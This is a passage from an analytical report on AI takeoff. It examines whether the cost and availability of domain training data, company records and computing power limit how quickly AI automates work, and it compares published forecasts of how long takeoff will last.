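At the same pay and with the same share going to experts, $100 billion a year would buy about 220,000 person-years of work. Recording 1,000 people for four months in every American occupation would take about 308,000 person-years, so that budget would pay for it in about 17 months. The recordings should cost less than this, because employers already pay people to do these jobs. If DePue's forecast is right, money would not be the main obstacle to collecting data on Davidson's scale, provided that workers and employers agreed to take part.

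A much better learning algorithm could reduce demand before then. DePue thinks progress on such algorithms is slow and unpredictable, and that the data will remain valuable in most cases anyway. His forecast therefore depends on models continuing to learn inefficiently, while Davidson assumes that this inefficiency will end.

### Automating office work with today's algorithms

Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, researchers at Anthropic, took a position between the two sides in a 2025 interview with Patel. Like Reed, they accepted that a model might have to learn every job separately. But Bricken said that data on white-collar tasks is so valuable and so easy to collect that we should expect AI to automate them within five years, even if progress in AI stopped and developers had to "hand spoon every single task to the model". Douglas, who did not expect progress to stop, agreed that current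 algorithms would be enough with the right data.

Their main argument is that the data costs very little compared with the salaries of the people who now do the work. Prices in 2026 support this. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga list 23,850 pairings of task and activity for the American economy. If AI labs commissioned 100 tasks for each pairing, each task would cost $200 to $2,000, plus $2,400 in computing. The total would be roughly $6 billion to $10 billion before the cost of copying software, which is less than OpenAI's computing budget for research and development.

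The advantage is smaller for rare jobs. Employers spend $8 billion a year on a job held by 100,000 people at $80,000 each, so $100 million of training data that automated the job would pay for itself in days. If only 500 people held the job, employers would spend $40 million a year on it, and the same data would take two and a half years to pay for itself even if the AI company captured all the savings.

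Patel challenged the claim and asked whether they meant recording everything people do at work. Douglas replied that if laboratories could pre-train on "every screen in America", they could design very different RL tasks. A model that had seen enough work to finish a whole project could learn from simple final results, such as whether a website stays up and whether people like it, and would no longer need someone to score every small step. This fits Patel's later account of RL, in which a model needs some initial ability before practice can help.

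Patel then objected that longer tasks need more time and computing power for each score. Bricken answered that people split difficult tasks up and rehearse the hard parts, and that models could do the same. Douglas conceded that progress in biology would depend partly on how fast cells grow, but he thought developers could run enough attempts in parallel for many other kinds of work.

Douglas and Bricken give no calculation for the five years in the conversation. The cost argument shows that companies would want to collect the data, but not that employers would let them. The phrase "enough of the right kinds of data" also makes the claim hard to refute, because anyone can blame a failure on the wrong kind of data. Douglas and Bricken would be clearly wrong only if laboratories recorded a job thoroughly, trained models on the recordings and still could not automate it.

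### What the spending and the open models show

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel treats laboratories' spending on data as evidence that data drives progress and that each skill needs its own data. If practice at programming and maths improved everything else, laboratories would have much less reason to pay for examples as specialised as polished Word files. One founder told Barber and Denain that maths tasks are easy to create but transfer less well, and another interviewee thought demand for them might be shrinking. Researchers have also found patchy transfer in small models.

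Davidson is more hopeful about the same market, and told Transformer that "the market economy will find a way". Sellers have organised thousands of person-years of expert work within about two years, which suggests that AI laboratories can quickly buy coverage of a field that has plenty of experts.

We can't tell from total spending which of these views is right. If models improve enough to halve the cost of teaching them each field, and laboratories respond by teaching them three times as many fields, spending rises by half even though the models need less data per field. The cost of bringing a model to a fixed standard in one field after another would be a better measure, but laboratories keep those figures private.

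Patel also cites as evidence the four-month lag of open models behind closed ones, which he attributes to copying from the closed models' outputs. The figure is Epoch AI's average since January 2026 on an index that combines many tests.

The lag is short despite a large difference in resources. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Something other than computing power must be helping the two Chinese companies keep up, and copied data is a plausible explanation.

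But they may also have bought the data. Kourabi and Patel think that Surge sells to the Chinese laboratories Moonshot and Z.ai, and that environments from sellers like it greatly improved two of their models. Micro1 can sell some of its data to several customers, and its founder has accused competitors of helping Chinese developers in this way. Both explanations support the idea that data matters, but they have different implications for speed. If laboratories buy the same coverage and catch up within months, that is evidence that money can close gaps quickly. If they copy a closed model's answers, the four months measure only how long it takes to copy a skill someone else has already taught a model, and collecting the original data could have taken years.

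The size of the lag also depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cybersecurity and about seven for reasoning about furniture assembly. DePue thinks Anthropic leads in cybersecurity because it collected data specifically for that field, and he expects models to diverge as laboratories gather more private data. A longer lag in a field like this would fit his view, but differences in computing power or technique could also cause it. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, says these indexes test models in simple set-ups rather than in the coding tools that developers train them to use.

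An experiment by Dwarkesh Podcast gives more direct evidence. It found that between 2019 and 2025, better data reduced the computing power needed for pre-training by a factor of 12, and better model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The experiment used small models, and the better data was mostly better selections of web pages, so it doesn't show how much bought expert data adds.

### Why companies keep their records

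Experts can reconstruct a typical piece of work, but only companies have records of what happened over years of real work. Foody himself says in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026) that the clearest picture of economically valuable work "lives inside enterprises".

Davidson explains in the Forethought essay that companies refuse to share these records because private data often gives them an advantage over their competitors. If an AI company trains a general model on the data, those competitors can pay to use the same model. Firms that sell AI to businesses therefore promise never to train on customers' data. One reader of *A Stargate for Data* expects large companies to insist that suppliers delete everything they receive, and to switch suppliers at the first sign of cheating.

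AI companies behave the same way when their own secrets are at risk, as they showed by leaving Scale AI. Mercor also lost Meta as a customer after a security breach, as Dina reported in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (2026). A supplier's promise not to misuse data doesn't protect a customer if the supplier fails to keep the data safe.

Even a company that owns both an AI laboratory and the records may not train models on those records quickly. Google runs Docs, Sheets and Gmail, and its product managers can see how hundreds of millions of people use them. Kourabi and Patel think Google will eventually train its models on this behaviour, but say internal politics makes this harder than a purely technical problem would be.

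Laboratories can also seek data from owners who no longer have a business to protect. Kourabi and Patel believe that buyers are acquiring failed start-ups for their private code, which can supply new programming tasks. Laboratories could get emails and accounts the same way, though these would show how an unsuccessful company worked and might contain other people's confidential information.

### Paying enough to overcome a refusal

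Davidson's first answer is that an AI company could pay more for the data than it is worth to its owner. A manufacturer can use its know-how only in its own factories, while an AI that learned it could be useful throughout the economy. The AI company might therefore offer more than the manufacturer's total expected profits, perhaps paying in the AI company's shares. Davidson thinks such sales are rare today because AI cannot yet create nearly as much value from the data.

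The price, though, depends on how much of the value the AI company keeps. Suppose a manufacturer expects $50 billion in future profits from its know-how, and an AI trained on its records would create $200 billion of value. If competition between AI companies leaves 80% of this value with their customers, the AI company earns $40 billion and cannot afford the deal. Paying in shares might help, because the manufacturer would also get part of the AI company's other profits. But a chief executive who expects AI to change the economy slowly will value those shares less than the AI company does.

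Some owners may hold out for a better price even when a deal would benefit everyone. Their bargaining power depends on whether the buyer can do without them. Suppose ten law firms have similar records and an AI company needs any three sets. If a firm refuses and three competitors sell, it loses its advantage and receives nothing, so each firm has a reason to sell early. If the AI company needs all ten sets, every firm can demand most of the gain, and the negotiations may fail. A firm with unique records, such as a leading chip manufacturer, has similar power. Davidson accepts that owners may hold out to get a better price or because they want to keep running their own businesses.

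His answer is therefore most convincing for common office work, where many firms have similar records and former employees can supply much of the rest. It is least convincing for rare industrial knowledge, which would also be the hardest for a laboratory to recreate.

### Training a model for one company

Davidson finds his second answer more convincing. An AI company could agree to train a model on one firm's records for that firm's exclusive use. The firm would keep its advantage, which would then be in a model as well as in its staff. Learning would be slower than if many firms pooled their data, because each model would be trained only on its own firm's work.

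One reader of *A Stargate for Data* suggests a version that requires even less trust. A model that could learn on the job would train inside the customer's systems, and the AI lab that built it would receive nothing back. Customers would have much less reason to refuse, but what a model learned at one hospital would not help the next hospital's model.

Tailoring a model also has to pay for itself. Suppose a firm needs the 300 tasks priced earlier, at $1.32 million, to automate work that takes a tenth of its analysts' time. If each analyst costs $150,000 a year, a bank with 200 analysts would save $3 million a year and recover the cost in about five months. A firm with ten analysts would save $150,000 a year and need almost nine years, even if the system never required maintenance. Small firms would have to wait for a shared product, which needs pooled data or a standard way of working.

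Foody says that firms can start from an open model and train it with "a fraction of the resources required at the frontier". He sells this service, but he is probably right that a smaller model would reduce computing costs. If a more efficient learner needed only 30 tasks, the bill would fall to about $400,000, and the small firm could recover it in under three years. Three quarters of the $400,000 would go on the copied software. A system that learned by watching staff use the real program would avoid that cost, so the economics of Davidson's second answer depend heavily on the learning method he expects automated researchers to find.

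A company that signs an exclusive agreement may still not have the right to share its records. A bank's files contain its clients' secrets, and a hospital's contain its patients' medical histories. The bank or hospital may need permission from these people, or may have promised not to use their information for anything else. Davidson says the law might delay some uses of customer data, though he doubts it will. He also accepts that employees may resist training their replacements, and that firms may not trust an AI company to keep to the agreement.

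Some firms have already begun to work with AI companies. Barber and Denain list partnerships between Anthropic and Benchling, which makes software for biologists, and between OpenAI and the commerce companies Shopify and Stripe. They do not know the terms, but think the partners probably help create environments or tasks. That would teach the AI companies how the software works without necessarily giving them customers' records. Amazon, by contrast, has blocked most AI agents from its site and sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping tool. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI was negotiating for access, and that Amazon might grant it only if OpenAI used Amazon's cloud services and chips.

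Davidson expects competition to wear down such resistance, because once one company in an industry adopts AI, the others will find it very hard not to follow. Foody says Mercor's growth has accelerated as companies outside AI begin to test and train their own models. 茄子, in an account of Mercor's finances, lists Citi and the investment firm Blue Owl among its customers. But customers other than model developers spent only about $55 million in total with Mercor in the first half of 2026. Mercor expects AI start-ups and large companies to bring in more revenue than the model developers by 2028.

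## Forecasts of the pace and what they assume

Forecasters rarely estimate how long it will take to collect data from each field. They usually forecast the length of the whole takeoff, and that total either includes the time for collecting data without stating it or leaves it out. Many also forecast when AI will automate AI research, which is a separate question. A person can expect AI research to be automated within two years and still think AI will need another twenty years to learn most other jobs.

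### Dates and lengths

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, forecasts only a date in *Automating AI Research*. In May 2026 he put the chance that AI would be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028 at about 60%, and gave 30% for 2027. Part of his evidence is that the best AI score on a test of reproducing published papers' results from their code rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. But when AI systems fine-tuned small models in the spring of 2026, they achieved only about half the improvement that human researchers had. His figure for 2027 is lower because he thinks AI can't yet invent radically new ideas.

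Clark calls this progress toward automated research a "takeoff", though most of the takeoff, as this report defines it, would come afterwards. He doesn't estimate how long AI would then need to learn law or nursing, but he expects slow physical steps, such as drug trials, to hold up parts of the economy.

Forecasts of how long takeoff will last depend on the starting point. In 2023 Davidson estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them, assuming it reaches that point by 2100. He gave a 25% chance that this would take under a year, 50% for under three years and 80% for under ten. When he counted only tasks in AI research, the chances fell to 10%, 30% and 70%. He expected AI to take over research sooner than other work, so by the time it could do 20% of all tasks, it would already be speeding up its own development.

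Davidson treated the availability of training data as one of several reasons some tasks might be much harder to automate than others, and did not assign it a separate delay. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) reports that by 2025 Davidson gave a 50% chance that fully automated AI research would fit three years of normal progress into one. In his 2026 essay, he allows about another year for AI to learn most work in competitive industries.

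### AI 2027's one-year takeoff

Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote their forecast to accompany AI 2027, a detailed scenario of how AI might become superintelligent. They assume that a "superhuman coder" arrives in March 2027. Their median estimate is that superintelligence would follow about one year later if nobody added computing power for training.

They split this period into three steps. For each, they guess how long human researchers would need without AI and how many times faster AI would make the work at the start and end of the step.

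| Step | Humans alone | Speed-up, start to end | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 times | 0.3 years |
| To an AI researcher far better than any human | 19 years | 25 to 250 times | 0.3 years |
| To superintelligence in every field | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 times | 0.16 years |

The speed-up grows exponentially during each step. If humans alone would need *H* years, and the speed-up rises from *m* to *n*, then:

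time with AI = *H* × (1 − *m*/*n*) / (*m* × ln(*n*/*m*))

For the second step, this gives 19 × 0.9 / (25 × 2.3), or about 0.3 years. The three steps add up to 118 years of human research, so the one-year forecast depends on the speed-up growing enormously. If it stopped growing at 25, the same steps would take about five years.

In AI 2027, the last step takes about two months and includes learning every field outside AI research. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect many of an excellent AI researcher's skills to transfer, so they allow only part of that time for learning the other fields. Nearly the whole dispute about domain data is therefore about a period that they expect to last less than two months.

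They do consider inefficient learning earlier on. They give a 30% chance that turning a superhuman coder into a superhuman researcher will be a scientific problem, for example because the AI needs too much data. They guess that people would take about five years to solve it, which the formula converts to six months. They also expect synthetic data to ease the need for human data, but note that it is easier to make for coding than for choosing experiments, because code is easier to check, and the same difficulty would affect most other professions.

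Their 80% range for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100. Forecasters from FutureSearch gave longer medians for the first two steps, about half a year and one year. In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuition.

### The later AI Futures forecasts

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) replaced these estimates. It starts from an "automated coder", which can replace a company's whole programming staff. Lifland gives a 30% chance that superintelligence follows within a year and a 60% chance within three years. The model alone gave 26% and 43%. He raised both figures mainly because AI might also automate chip-making and the wider economy, and because laboratories might turn to research that needs less computing power.

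The chance Lifland gives of a takeoff within a year is well below the even odds that AI 2027's median implies. The two forecasts aren't strictly comparable, because Lifland measures takeoff from the automated coder, an easier and therefore earlier milestone than AI 2027's superhuman coder. He also gives a 40% chance that takeoff lasts longer than three years.

The new model assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms. Lifland acknowledges that data might hold progress back more than the model assumes, especially where synthetic data is unreliable. This is one reason he moved his median date from late 2030 to mid-2032. He doesn't list it among his main adjustments to takeoff length, although a shortage of data for other fields would matter most after AI had automated programming. Kokotajlo finds it especially plausible that current AI is limited by data efficiency and learning on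 the job. He trusts the model less on takeoff speed than on dates.

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount. They now expect takeoff to start sooner, but the revision doesn't change how long they expect it to last.

### Why others expect many years

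Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* explains how a takeoff could last decades if a shortage of computing power limits AI progress while factory construction and regulation limit automation. AI would then improve a little, automate a little more of the economy, including chip factories, and use the results to improve again. AI 2027 counters that better researchers get more out of the same computing power.

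Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* disputes this answer. In it, Erdil and Barnett argue that research needs experiments as well as thought, and that extra thought can only partly replace missing experiments. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. One estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7, and Erdil and Barnett say that a similar value in AI research would end a software explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold.

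In the standard economic formula, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 and thought and experiments mattering equally at the start, unlimited AI researchers with a fixed supply of experiments could speed research up by at most 2^(0.7/0.3), or about five times. The forecast in AI 2027 depends on speed-ups of hundreds of times. Epoch's writers admit that nobody has a good estimate of the elasticity for AI research. The data they mean comes from experiments on AI models, which a laboratory with enough chips could run without access to anyone's workplace.

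They also expect a different order, with automation spreading through the economy first and reaching research later. They judge that abstract reasoning alone is enough for only six of 14 tasks that a medical scientist does, so AI good enough to do the whole job could probably already do many routine jobs. They expect AI to take over jobs "over several years or even decades". If they are right, the time from automated research to automated work could be very short, because most of a long takeoff would have happened before research was automated.

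Narayanan and Kapoor expect transformative effects to take decades. As Second Thoughts summarises their argument, each advance has to go from invention to product to adoption, and then to changes in how organisations work, and earlier stages need feedback from later ones. They point to missing data, safety and the slow reorganisation of firms, and also to a limit on how far AI can surpass people. They predicted, for instance, that AI would not forecast elections meaningfully better than trained humans.

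Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, also expects highly capable AI to arrive later, but thinks its effects will spread fast once it does. He expects AI that can fully automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs in "the next decade or two", and thinks learning on the job may take another five to ten years to reach human level. His example is a biologist deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. A laboratory could train a model to do this, but the next biology lab prepares its slides differently, and nobody can build a training programme for every such detail.

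He doesn't think slow adoption explains AI's modest economic effect so far. An AI that learned like a person could read a company's files in minutes and would be easier for firms to take on than a new employee. But he doesn't expect the first laboratory with such an AI to pull far ahead of the others, because he thinks the ability will improve in stages and competitors will copy it. He also expects diminishing returns from deployment, since the millionth AI consultant will learn little that the first thousand hadn't already learned.

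Reed's estimate is the most directly about data. Reed told Transformer that repeated rounds of data collection would take several extra years. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* instead predicts that friction will build up within AI development, so that additional AI researchers increasingly repeat each other's work and progress is closer to linear than exponential.

| Forecast | Counts from | Counts to | Length | Domain data |
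|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks | AI able to do all of them | even chance of under 3 years | one of several causes of delay |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025 | superhuman coder | superintelligence | about 1 year | skills transfer; synthetic data helps |
| Lifland, December 2025 | automated coder | superintelligence | 60% chance of under 3 years | improves in step with algorithms |
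| Reed, 2026 | automated AI research | AI able to do most work | several years longer than on the rapid view | arrives through deployment |
| Epoch AI | the present | automation of most jobs | several years to decades | secondary to computing power |
| Patel, 2025 | the present | AI able to do 95% of knowledge-work jobs | 10 to 20 years | AI must learn on the job |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | the present | transformed economy | decades | arrives through deployment |

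The last three forecasts start from the present, so they look slower than they would if they started when AI automates its own research. If that happened in 2030 and the AI Patel forecasts arrived in 2037, only seven of the 12 years in his forecast would come after research was automated.

### Whether AI already sustains its own acceleration

Takeoff could begin before AI has fully automated research, if each improvement already helped researchers enough to bring the next one sooner. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tested whether this could continue without more human researchers or computing power. Their rough answer is that the feedback isn't strong enough yet but is getting stronger. In their model, progress sustains its own acceleration if:

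return to research × effect of AI ability on research effort × effect of algorithms on AI ability > 1

They estimate the first term at about 1, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. The third term is about 6.5 when they measure ability on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The second term therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, so each extra point on the index must raise research effort by more than about 15%.

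They estimated how far off this is using a 16-point rise since February 2025. Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive. If AI made no difference to their productivity at the start of that rise, their productivity grew about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). Reaching the threshold would have required about a ninefold gain over the same 16 points.

The 9% is an average, however, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been rising. If it rose in a straight line from zero, it would now be about 18% per point, which is above the threshold. But they consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. A twofold gain, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, would give an average of 4% and a current value of about 9%. Whether AI has crossed the threshold therefore depends on the size of the gain, which nobody has measured well.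 In a note published by METR (2026), two of the researchers call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

This calculation gives data no value of its own, though extended versions of the model include it. In one version, a shortage of data can limit AI's abilities. In another, a growing economy produces more data, which improves AI further. Cunningham and colleagues found few estimates of what laboratories spend on data. They cite Millidge, on whom Reed relies, and Ho and colleagues on the role of data in past progress. Ho and colleagues argued in 2024 that most progress in algorithms lets models learn more from the same amount of data.

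Another version separates the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the economy, and it expresses Reed's prediction mathematically. The narrow abilities accelerate only if the feedback loops have a total strength above 1. For broad abilities, the model adds a term for how the benefit they get from better algorithms changes. Suppose the loops have a strength of 1.2, but each 1% improvement in algorithms reduces that benefit by 0.3%. The total for broad abilities is then 0.9, so their growth slows even while AI research accelerates. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that missing data could cause such a decline. They also think a narrow system might discover a highly sample-efficient algorithm, which would quickly spread the progress to other fields, as Davidson expects.

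### What groups of people expect

Survey questions are more often about when AI will reach some level than about how long takeoff will last. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median date for human-level AI was 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition. The AI Futures Project points out that the answers also changed greatly when the researchers asked for a year instead of a probability.

One forecast from August 2025 addresses speed more directly. Experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records at prediction, estimated the chance that effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Cunningham and colleagues report a median of 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. The question covers only the start of an explosion in AI progress, and a threefold acceleration could happen without AI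 learning law or nursing any faster.

A survey in March 2024 asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine that everyone at their company had 30 AI copies, each working 30 times as fast, while computing power kept growing at its recent rate. They estimated how much this 900-fold increase in labour would speed up "the overall pace of frontier lab AI capabilities progress". Their answers ranged from about 1.5 to 20 times the current pace, with an average of about five. Kokotajlo and Lifland raised this average to 24 by doubling it to count only software progress and multiplying it by 2.5 because every AI would match the company's best researcher.

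Neither question mentions data from other fields. A 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, provides some evidence about adoption. Nine in ten executives reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three. Executives know their own firms well but have no special knowledge of how quickly AI will improve.

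### How earlier forecasts have fared

Nobody can yet test the accuracy of forecasts of takeoff length, because AI has not fully automated AI research. The evidence so far concerns the forecast dates and the assumptions behind them.

The AI 2027 team has changed its forecast dates several times. *Timelines Forecast* notes that in May 2025 Lifland's estimates became somewhat later. The December 2025 model then made the median for full coding automation about three to five years later, mostly because the team now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. A few months afterward, the team moved the median earlier again. The December shift was longer than the one-year takeoff the team was forecasting, and it came mainly from a part of the model that also determines takeoff speed.

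Some slower forecasts have also needed correction. Davidson's 2023 model predicted AI that could do all cognitive work by about 2040, but computing power and algorithms improved faster than he had assumed. According to the AI Futures Project, the same model with newer data gives a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s. His mistake was about the speed of AI development, so it doesn't show whether he was right about the last, hardest tasks.

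Early evidence on Epoch AI's expected order of automation is mixed. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied in 2025 that companies would automate AI research early because they have the incentive and the data. The large gains reported among Anthropic's engineers, and the near absence of gains among executives elsewhere, fit this reply better. But Epoch's claim concerns full automation, and AI has not replaced those engineers, who still work with it. Barnett, who also co-founded Mechanize, still named "data and compute bottlenecks" as obstacles in 2026, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*.

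Patel says models are becoming more *impressive* at the rate fast forecasters predict, but more *useful* at the rate slow forecasters predict. The executives' answers fit his claim about usefulness, but they can't show whether missing skills or slow adoption is the cause.

### How much of the difference comes from data

The table uses AI 2027's numbers to roughly compare a shortage of data with a shortage of computing power. It keeps AI 2027's estimates of how long humans alone would need and changes one assumption at a time. The four years for data is an invented figure to represent Reed's "several".

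| Assumption | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| AI 2027's median | about 1 year |
| Data for other fields adds four years | about 5 years |
| Speed-up stops growing at 25 times | about 5 years |
| Speed-up stops growing at 5 times | about 24 years |

An elasticity of 0.7 would imply a fivefold limit, which delays takeoff far more than Reed's data problem does. The real delay would be shorter than 24 years, because laboratories would obtain more chips in the meantime. The two delays also overlap. If limited computing power stretched takeoff over a decade or more, companies would have time to record most jobs, and collecting data might add very little further delay. Domain data matters most if AI research accelerates as much as AI 2027 forecasts.

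Kokotajlo and Lifland give one piece of evidence against such a low limit. They asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone in the company were as good as its best researcher rather than its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times, about half of it from choosing better experiments. Better judgement could therefore produce more progress from the same number of experiments, though eight friends are a small and unrepresentative sample.

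Reed and AI 2027 disagree mostly about data, while Patel disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor mostly about adoption. Patel, Narayanan and Kapoor all think AI must learn through real work, but Patel expects firms to adopt AI almost at once when it can learn this way well. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect safety and reorganisation to take many years even with unlimited data. Davidson's 2023 estimates also have use lagging behind ability. He thought AI would go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them in about three years, but that its actual use would take about ten years to go from 20% to over 95%.

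Governments and the public could also slow AI deliberately, which would affect its abilities as well as its use. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Fewer data centres would mean fewer experiments, which would reduce the speed-up that AI 2027 depends on. AI 2027's forecast of when the superhuman coder will arrive assumes that neither governments nor AI companies choose to slow down.
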